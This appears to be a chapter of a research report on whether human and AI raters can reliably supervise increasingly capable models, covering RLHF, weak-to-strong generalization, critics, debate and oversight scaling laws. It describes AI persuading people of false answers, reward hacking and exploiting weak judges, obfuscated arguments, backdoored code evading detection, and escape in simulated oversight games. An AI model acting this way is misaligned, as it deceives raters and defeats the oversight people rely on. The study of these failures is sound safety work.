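Quiz takers became more resistant to Claude's persuasion with practice. Agreement with Claude started about 13 percentage points above agreement with human persuaders and fell by about one point per question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, their agreement with Claude on later questions fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Someone who catches a model in one mistake may judge its next answer more sceptically. A rater who sees isolated answers from many unnamed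 models cannot learn this way.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded people partly by expressing more certainty. Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than human persuaders did, which statistically accounted for about a fifth of its advantage over them. But in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' experiments, the AI used fewer such words than people did and was still more persuasive. Certainty may matter more in a quick quiz, where Claude wrote about 70 words per question, than in a long political discussion with dozens of claims.

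### From changed minds to ratings

Models in the persuasion experiments were told to persuade people of a given position. In ordinary RLHF, the policy can usually choose its conclusion as well as its arguments, and the quiz results suggest that this freedom favours the truth. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong, so a model rewarded for agreement and free to choose its answer would have done best to argue for the right one. But these questions were fairly easy, since people working alone got 70% of them right. If most people start out believing the wrong answer, that answer may be easier to defend.

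Participants in the political experiments were also not asked or paid to find errors. Annotators who have to check facts, and have the time and tools to do so, would catch some of the false claims that these participants missed, but not all of them. Wen and colleagues' raters were paid, and they still accepted more wrong answers from RLHF-trained models. The size of the effects on political opinions therefore cannot be used to predict how much accuracy a normal RLHF pipeline would lose.

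Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people to rate their conversation partner, and these ratings are the closest thing to an RLHF rating in these experiments. When the researchers limited the speed and length of the AI's replies, its ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much people had learned both fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Its ratings for how well it understood people and how enjoyable it was fell by about half as much. Training on the first two ratings would probably reward long, fast replies full of claims. It would do little to reward accuracy, because people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

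## Can a model become better than its raters can judge?

OpenAI's models now write proofs that very few of the people who rate chatbot answers could follow, so models are not limited to what their raters can evaluate. A model could surpass its raters because they can recognise good work that they couldn't produce themselves. It might also apply what it learned on easy tasks to hard ones, or earn rewards that don't come from people.

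### Recognising work that raters could not produce

Jan Leike, one of the researchers who established RLHF in 2017, argues in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many domains. Sports fans can see who is playing well without being able to play, people can choose a smartphone without knowing how to build one, and most people can recognise a good joke even though few can write one.

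Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 can take 24 divisions if you try the primes in order, but confirming that 89 × 97 is right takes one multiplication. Leike mentions that computer scientists widely believe some problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but not find quickly.

Training can make a policy more reliable than its raters' individual judgements. Suppose that 10% of a model's jokes are funny, and raters choose a funny joke over an unfunny one 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1. Training at an optimisation strength of β = 2 then multiplies the odds of a funny joke by 4², or 16, which raises the share of funny jokes to 64%. At β = 5, the share reaches 99%. Like a majority vote, training follows the raters' average tendency, so their random mistakes matter little as long as they choose the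 funny joke more often than not.

Leike's principle works less well when a serious fault can be anywhere in a long piece of work. In a proof with 200 steps, one false step ruins the argument, and a reader who has time to check 40 steps at random has a 20% chance of reaching it. Large programs pose the same problem. Leike notes that people are not very good at finding bugs, although they can usually confirm one that someone else points out.

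He also acknowledges exceptions to the principle. Encrypting a message, for instance, is much easier than breaking the encryption. A program with a deliberately hidden security hole may be another, because hiding the hole can take less work than finding it.

Leike expects RLHF to start failing when models take on tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate reliably. AI progress keeps letting models attempt harder tasks, but it does not by itself help people judge harder ones. His principle therefore explains how a model can become better than its raters at a task, but it does not remove the limit on what they can evaluate.

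Leike thinks research is easier to judge than to do, including research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. That is debatable. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), he says that what makes alignment research good is "a really difficult question". Even if judging a research report is easier than writing one, raters may not judge it accurately enough to train on. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study agreed on only 55% of pairs of literature reports.

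### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Developers could collect ratings only on work that people judge well, and hope that the model applies the same standards to harder work. Leike calls the most extreme version of this approach "the RLHF YOLO story". The approach is hard to test directly, because researchers would need to know the right answers to questions where people can't judge the model's answers.

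In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) got around this by replacing the human supervisor with a small language model. They trained this "weak supervisor" on some of the examples from tasks with known answers, then used it to label new ones. A larger model, the "student", learned from those labels, including the mistakes in them. The researchers also trained the larger model on the correct answers to get a ceiling for its performance.

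They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right and the larger model gets 85% right when trained on correct answers, a gap of 25 percentage points. If the larger model gets 70% right when trained on the supervisor's labels instead, it has recovered 10 of those 25 points, or 40% of the gap. It would recover none of the gap if it only matched the supervisor's 60%, and all of it if it reached 85%.

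The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language benchmarks, a set of chess puzzles, and reward modelling with data from ChatGPT.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by ordinary training | Method that helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Encouraging the student to trust its own confident answers |
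| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Training models of intermediate size in turn |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training without labels |

The student models outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting. The students had already learned a great deal from text, so the supervisors' labels did not need to teach them the task from scratch. A few imperfect labels could be enough to indicate which of their existing abilities to use.

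The poor result for reward modelling matters most for RLHF. In the invented example, recovering 10% of the gap would raise accuracy only from 60% to 62.5%. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to models much more capable than people. Leike, a co-author, agrees that this is some evidence against RLHF, but warns that people differ from small models. He said in 2024 that people could still usually tell whether a chatbot's response was good.

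The "correct" answers in the reward-modelling test were people's choices between responses, so the ceiling measures how well a large model can predict human preferences. A student could reach that ceiling and still share people's biases. The researchers also did not train a policy on the resulting reward models, so they did not measure how the lost accuracy would affect a chatbot's behaviour.

### Copying the supervisor's errors

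The student can fit its training labels by giving the correct answer or by predicting what the supervisor would say. The labels distinguish between these strategies only when the supervisor is wrong, and then they reward predicting the mistake. For example, a rater who believes that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis would reward a model for repeating that belief, even if the model had learned from medical texts that it is false.

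With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw this tendency in practice. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

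The student also agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. Suppose a supervisor answers 600 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. A perfect student would agree with it 600 times. If the student agrees 800 times, it must have copied at least 200 of the 400 mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, which is encouraging because they had more capacity to learn those errors.

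On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues reduced this copying by adding a training term that makes the student more confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. In the invented example, accuracy would rise from about 66% to 80%. The method relies on the student already being right more often than its supervisor, and it made smaller students slightly worse.

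Burns and colleagues name two limitations of their experiments, and both suggest that the results are too optimistic about human supervision of more capable models. First, human supervisors may be easier to imitate than the small models that acted as supervisors in the experiments. A language model reads an enormous amount of human writing and can learn from it what people believe and which mistakes they make, but the larger models being trained had no comparable experience of small models' mistakes. Second, the larger models' training text contained good human answers to many of the test tasks, which may have made the right answers easier to bring out. A model doing work beyond anything people have written would have no such examples.

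### Results since 2023

Later work shows that a student can also do worse than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers when the supervisor had to label images unlike those it was trained on. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs distorted by effects such as blur and noise, the student did worse than the supervisor for 11 of 19 kinds of distortion. Raters who move from familiar questions to much harder ones face a similar change, although results for distorted photographs may not carry over to language models.

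More labels may not help. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its statistical framework, a model trained on biased labels does not converge on the truth however many labels it receives. Adding data from easier tasks does not generally fix this if that data is also biased. The paper proposes a procedure with better theoretical guarantees but describes it as impractical to implement.

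Some researchers now focus on choosing better labels or supervisors. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the most useful of the imperfect labels for training reward models that judge reasoning in biology. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing supervisors by what students learn from them. If two supervisors are each right 80% of the time, but one makes scattered mistakes and the other is always wrong about the same topic, a student can learn the second one's mistakes much more easily. Burns and colleagues' early experiments suggest that students generalise better when their supervisor's errors are hard to imitate.

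This research makes it plausible that models can generalise somewhat beyond their raters, but it gives developers little reason to rely on this for reward models, where the measured gains were smallest and the supervisors' biases matter most.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Verifiable rewards avoid the problem of imitating a rater, because no rater judges the answer. To train a model to program, a developer supplies a task and unit tests, each of which runs the model's program on an input and compares the output with the expected one. The policy writes several programs, and training makes the ones that pass more probable. For mathematics, a computer can compare the final answer with a known one, or a proof checker can test every step of a proof written in a formal language.

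The person who sets up the check doesn't need to know how to solve the problem or follow the solution. Leike makes this point with chess, where you don't need to understand a player's strategy to see who won. Chess programs that learned from the results of their own games play far better than any person.

An automatic check also gives full weight to differences that raters barely notice. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts, and a correct solution is worth one point more than an incorrect one. With a perfect check, training at β = 5 multiplies the odds of a correct solution by 148 and raises the success rate to 60%. If the reward comes from raters whose attention multiplier is 0.1, a correct solution gets only 0.1 points more than an incorrect one, and the same training raises the success rate to 1.6%.

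The policy does have to succeed occasionally. If every attempt fails, they all earn the same reward, which gives training no basis for favoring one attempt over another. Developers can avoid this by starting with easier problems or by giving partial credit, such as for each test a program passes.

Automatic checks also cost much less than expert ratings, which matters when training requires huge numbers of attempts. In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said of grading long proofs for reinforcement learning that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (2025). The following month, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It credited advances in reinforcement learning and said the same system had helped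 train the model that came second in a major programming contest. But OpenAI did not disclose how it had rewarded the proofs, so these successes cannot be attributed to automatic checks alone. Wen and colleagues' control run is more direct evidence, because rewarding true correctness made their models more accurate.

### What automatic checks leave out

A program can pass every test and still be wrong. Wen and colleagues' programming task had an average of 34 tests per problem. If a bug affects one input in 1,000, 34 randomly chosen tests will miss it about 97% of the time. Training makes this worse when it rewards programs for passing an incomplete set of tests, as it did in that experiment. Tests also reveal little about qualities that nobody thought to test, such as whether other programmers can maintain the code.

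Checking only the final answer to a math problem has a similar weakness. A policy can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the reward then reinforces both.

For other tasks, a developer could only check the outcome by letting something bad happen, which nobody would want to do in training. Leike gives the example of whether an AI agent's actions harmed someone. In other cases the outcome arrives too late or has too many possible causes, as with the effect of career advice on someone's life ten years later.

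Some questions have no outcome that would settle them. Two of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed about whether a response should remind users that they are talking to an AI. A program can easily detect the reminder, but someone has to decide whether to reward it. An automatic check applies that decision consistently but doesn't show whether it was right.

Rewarding only correctness can also make a model's work harder for people to judge, because the reward does not favour clarity. Leike describes an experiment at OpenAI that trained a model on primary-school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. As training continued, people who had 45 seconds to assess each solution became less accurate. The task was easy and the time limit very short, so the effect may be smaller in other settings. In Wen and colleagues' control run, for example, raters' confidence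 in their verdicts on programs matched their accuracy better after the training.

### Checked and unchecked mathematics

OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. The release included 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

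About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). By contrast, Quartz (2026) reported at the time that all ten results OpenAI had released in August came with complete Lean proofs.

When a manuscript has no Lean proof, specialists have to find any errors by reading it. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). These numbers are not an error rate, because specialists had barely started reading. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be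 correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

Poor writing makes such errors harder to find. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that one mathematician found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. His reaction does not establish whether the proof is correct, since an editor swayed by the prose might reject a correct proof or accept a false one. Lean's check does not depend on the quality of the prose.

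However, Lean checks only the formal version of a proof, which may differ from the written one. In September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, together with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the Lean code often imposes stronger conditions than the corresponding written results, so it does not guarantee that the written proof is correct.

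Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians could therefore be confident in the result and still be misled by the argument they read to understand it.

The most extreme case so far is a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical foundation of particle physics. OpenAI announced it on 26 October but withheld the text while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Even if experts can eventually judge a proof of this length, a developer could not collect thousands of these judgments to train a model.

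OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the October release, does not explain how the company trained the model, so it is unclear from the manuscripts whether the model's abilities came from automatic checks, human ratings or something else. But the manuscripts show that a model can produce work faster than experts can evaluate it, and that some of this work is correct even though most raters could not have judged it.

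### A limit on what ratings can reward

A model can become more capable than its human raters, but their judgment limits what it can learn from their ratings. If a model can write both a correct proof and an incorrect one that looks just as good to every rater, ratings of these proofs will not train it to favor the correct one.

The model might still write the correct proof because a proof checker rewarded similar work, or because it learned to reason carefully on problems that people could judge. But the developer cannot tell from the ratings whether the proof is correct, since they would be the same either way. Burns and colleagues could measure how far their student models outperformed their supervisors only because they already had the correct answers.

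## Does help from AI let people judge harder work?

Scalable oversight uses AI to help people supervise work they could not judge on their own, such as by pointing out a false step in a long proof. In Xing's terms, it aims to raise the attention multiplier for differences that raters would otherwise miss.

A test of AI assistance should measure whether it makes people's judgments more accurate, since raters may like an assistant that misleads them. It should also compare assisted raters with the AI alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people answer difficult two-option questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning an OpenAI chatbot. But the chatbot's direct answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by copying them.

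### Critics that point out flaws

The simplest form of help is a written critique that describes a flaw in an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques of short summaries. For some summaries, a person deliberately planted a subtle flaw and recorded it. Raters who saw eight of the model's critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, while raters without help found it 27% of the time.

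The writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted raters'. But assisted raters made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. When raters judged the model's own summaries, help from critiques lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Those summaries contained no planted flaws, so the lower ratings may be more accurate or merely harsher.

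OpenAI applied the method to code with CriticGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and rank critiques of those programs. The researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. It caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program.

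CriticGPT also reported more bugs that did not exist. When contractors edited its critiques, the edited versions were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing invented bugs.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second rater read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second rater found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic probably did find real errors, but the 24% figure covers only answers it flagged, and some raters may have accepted wrong criticisms.

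The critics did not significantly improve contractors' accuracy in the experiment that measured it directly. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs solved a difficult competition problem, and they could not run the code. Leike, who managed the team, summed up the result as a "resounding 'maybe'". The researchers had to sample many programs to find wrong ones that could fool people, and the critic could not find the bugs in those programs either. RLHF may create the same difficulty, because it also selects for errors that raters miss.

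Newer models can find many planted errors, but their performance varies widely. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30; together they caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms or test whether the reviews would help a person judge the papers.

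### When are extra false alarms worth it?

A critic that finds more errors and raises more false alarms can make ratings better or worse, depending on how many answers are wrong. Suppose a rater working alone rejects 40% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. With a critic, the rater rejects 70% of wrong answers and 15% of correct ones.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Accurate verdicts without critic | Accurate verdicts with critic | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers |
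|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 73% | 79% | 24% → 12% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 83.5% | 6% → 3% |

Let q be the share of wrong answers. The critic makes verdicts more accurate when

q · (rise in errors found) > (1 − q) · (rise in false alarms)

A critic that increases errors found by 30 percentage points and false alarms by 10 helps only if more than 25% of the answers are wrong. As a model improves, its critic has to raise fewer false alarms to remain useful by this measure. A developer may still want the critic if missing an error does more harm than rejecting a correct answer. When 10% of the answers are wrong, the critic prevents 30 missed errors per 1,000 answers and adds 90 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed error is more than three times as harmful as a false alarm.

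Training depends on the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers, which can increase even when raters' verdicts become less accurate on average. Suppose each answer's reward is the share of raters who would accept it. Without the critic, correct answers receive 0.95 and wrong ones 0.60, a difference of 0.35. With it, they receive 0.85 and 0.30, a difference of 0.55. If 10% of the model's answers are initially wrong, training at an optimisation strength of β = 5 reduces that share to 1.9% without the critic and 0.7% with it.

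This benefit depends on false alarms being spread randomly over correct answers. If the critic objects mainly to unusual solutions, training will teach the model to avoid them even when they are right. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new consistent biases while removing old ones. They did not train a model on ratings made with the critic's help because it would have been too expensive, so their experiments do not show whether such ratings produce better models.

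### Debate before a human judge

A critic's false objection can go unanswered. In debate, two copies of a model defend opposing answers and respond to each other's arguments, and a judge decides who is right. Training would reward the winner. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge who can't solve the problem can still follow the dispute well enough to pick the right side.

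Early debate experiments used questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that Michael and colleagues (2023) found debate more helpful than consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one assigned answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Recchia and colleagues note that judges in the same study became less accurate when a single consultant, with no opponent to reply, was more persuasive.

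The hidden story gave debaters more knowledge than the judge, but debate has not consistently beaten a judge working alone when the debaters and judge have the same information. Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each side made three arguments of at most 100 words about subjects such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The judges were not experts, and about half of them began with a false general belief about the subject. They chose between two statements before and after reading a debate.

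Judges who read debates improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy, while those who dealt with a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because these judges started below the 50% that guessing would give. Replacing their first answers with coin tosses would have produced about half of the improvement. The percentages also imply a group of only about 90 judges, which is too small to distinguish 57.6% clearly from chance. When the researchers added a second group who had also read debates, accuracy was 61.3%, which is unlikely to be luck.

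Verdicts that judges gave with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but made up only 28% of all verdicts. A developer could train on these confident verdicts alone, but would have far less data. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges correctly judged 70.1% of claims about COVID-19 after a debate. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs correctly judged 78.5%. When Carro and colleagues tested AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

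Seeing both sides can also make people harder to mislead. Half of Recchia and colleagues' participants read arguments for both answers before they questioned the chatbot. They did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong, but they were not clearly more accurate overall, and their stated confidence matched their accuracy less well.

Evenly matched debaters can still mislead a judge if the false answer is easier to argue for. Training may teach them to find persuasive arguments for false answers, given that AI can already out-persuade expert humans. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. They also cite Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found less reward hacking after debate training than after standard training on AI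 feedback. Debate may therefore reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

### Splitting work into parts

Developers can also divide a task into pieces that people can check. For a literature review, one person could check that each cited paper exists, another that it supports the claim it is cited for, and a third that the conclusions follow. Christiano and colleagues tried this with AI help on small puzzles in 2018, but their results do not show how well people could divide a research report.

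Small mistakes in checking add up when an answer has many parts. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, and a checker catches 80% of false claims but rejects 2% of true ones. If the checker rejects an answer whenever it rejects any claim, it will reject about 86% of answers with one false claim and 33% of answers with none.

Other errors are in how the parts fit together. In Wen and colleagues' study, the argument about open access journals used figures that did not support its conclusion, and someone who checked only the figures would miss this. People can also overlook a missing part even if they check every part that is present. All seven errors that escaped every system in Litvak's test were omissions.

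A model could exploit these gaps by spreading an argument over so many steps that nobody can find the false one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Carro and colleagues cite Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025), who propose a form of debate designed to reduce the problem, but that work is theoretical.

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. OpenAI tried this with primary-school mathematics problems in the experiment that Leike describes. It trained one model to solve each problem correctly, another to write a convincing wrong solution, and a third, smaller model to tell the solutions apart. As training continued, people judged the solutions more accurately and took less time. However, the first model solved considerably fewer problems than it could have with ordinary training. Leike suggests letting a model reason privately before writing a clear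 solution, which the researchers had not tried.

### Which cases should go to a person?

An AI rater can be better than people on average and still be worse on some cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers at Google DeepMind could use this to get more accurate ratings. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The AI rater split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

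The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Having people judge only those sentences, and using the AI rater for the rest, raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

This method helps only with errors in the AI rater's low-confidence verdicts. Its accuracy figures imply about 236 wrong verdicts, of which about 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The other 125, more than half, were on sentences the method would never send to people. To catch any of those, a developer would also need to have people check some confident verdicts, which would help only if people can recognise the errors in them.

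Jain and colleagues then gave people different parts of the AI rater's output for the uncertain sentences. Showing only search results and quoted evidence worked best. When the AI rater's verdict was right, this raised human accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without it, a difference that may be due to chance.

Adding the AI rater's reasoning and verdict raised human accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong. Overall, people did not clearly benefit from seeing the claims and the reasoning about each one. The display combined several kinds of help, so this is only weak evidence against splitting sentences into claims.

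People may copy an assistant because checking takes effort and the assistant is usually right. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to it. People can also ignore useful help. When Jain and colleagues showed people opposing arguments for two verdicts, their accuracy did not change, regardless of whether the AI rater was right or wrong, perhaps because they disregarded both arguments.

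An assistant can present evidence on several options instead of recommending one, an approach called Evaluative AI. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal content had to identify the relevant legal provision. When the AI made a mistake, people using Evaluative AI chose the correct provision 28 percentage points more often than those given conventional AI explanations.

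The best form of help also changes as raters gain experience. Jain and colleagues reached 91.3% accuracy overall by combining the AI rater with people who saw the evidence. Some of this improvement may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, combining the AI rater with practised raters who had no help gave 90.3% accuracy. Showing these raters the evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing them the full output with the AI rater's confidence made their judgments worse.

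### AI raters guided by written principles

Developers can also have an AI rater judge every case. The rater receives a prompt, two answers and a written principle, such as preferring the answer with fewer unsupported claims. Developers then train the policy on the rater's choices instead of human ones. The rater can read far more than a person in the same time, draw on knowledge that most annotators lack, and apply one principle to millions of answers.

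Judges applying the same principle can reach different verdicts. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked AI judges to choose between two designs for machine learning experiments that differed only by a planted flaw. The judges missed many of the flaws, and the order of the designs affected their choices. They favoured specific detail and conventional methods even when those features contained the flaw. LLM evaluators can also prefer sycophantic answers more often than people do.

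Comparing AI raters with people is a poor way to find such mistakes on hard work. In Hwang and colleagues' study, the AI judge agreed with an expert's overall preference on 51.6% of pairs of research reports, almost as often as two experts agreed with each other. But when the judge and an expert disagree, either could be wrong, and they may also make the same mistakes. Hwang and colleagues conclude that such comparisons work best for ranking whole systems, whereas RLHF needs reliable judgements of individual answers.

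People may also miss mistakes when they check an AI rater's verdicts directly. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct assessments. At these rates, if 10% of an AI rater's verdicts were wrong, experts checking 1,000 verdicts would catch 44 errors, miss 56 and disagree with 90 correct verdicts.

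AI raters therefore reduce the work of judging answers, but Jain and colleagues point out that people would still have to write the principles and evaluate the AI raters that apply them. When people cannot check the work themselves, evaluating the rater brings back the original problem. If the AI rater approves a long proof, someone needs a reason to trust that approval other than the rater's success on shorter ones. Hoping that its skill carries over means relying on generalisation, much as Burns and colleagues' experiments do.

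Planted flaws offer a partial solution. Leike suggests deliberately damaging an answer and testing whether a rater prefers the original. The damaged version is probably worse, even if nobody knows how good the original is. Developers can also train models to insert flaws that are severe but hard to notice. It is difficult, however, to make these flaws resemble a model's natural errors. For CriticGPT, contractors inserted bugs that were more severe and harder to find than those that raters had already caught in ChatGPT's code.

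Developers might also combine AI raters with debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies using debate to help a weaker AI judge produce training rewards, because ratings from a single AI can be easy to exploit. The people overseeing the training would still need to know whether the judge had picked the right side.

### Oversight as the gap grows

All these methods become harder to use as the model being judged becomes more capable relative to its judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with language models of different strengths in four games. In each game, one model acted as the overseer and another tried to defeat it. The overseer had to judge a debate, find a backdoor in a program, identify a secret opponent in the party game Mafia, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

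Engels and colleagues gave each model one Elo score as an overseer and another as an opponent. The Bradley-Terry model uses these scores to predict results. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so an overseer that trails its opponent by 400 points succeeds about 9% of the time. They assumed that a model's skill in a game stays flat until its general ability reaches some minimum, then rises in a straight line, and eventually levels off.

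The effect of general ability differed between games. On the main set of debate questions, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at defeating them. In the backdoor game, the models writing backdoors gained more from ability than the models trying to detect them. This was mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those written by weaker models.

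Engels and colleagues also calculated what happens when developers close a large gap in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. The table gives this overall chance for an invented game with a total gap of 400 points, in which each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both the overseer and the model it oversees.

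| Number of stages | Game favours neither side | Game favours the overseer by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Smaller steps make each stage easier but add more chances to fail. They help here only when the game favours the overseer, and even then two stages work better than four. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors and 9.4% for the escape story. These rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. The debate figure is less reassuring than its lead over the others suggests, because a judge choosing between two sides by coin toss would be right half the time.

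These estimates hold only if the fitted lines continue to hold and the games resemble real oversight. The backdoors were simpler than real attacks, and the researchers assumed that debaters would sincerely oppose each other instead of cooperating to deceive the judge. They measured general ability with Chatbot Arena scores, which are based on votes by people who may miss errors. The overseers were all AI models, so the percentages are not success rates for human raters. Unlike the overseers in this calculation, human judges do not become more capable with each new generation of models.
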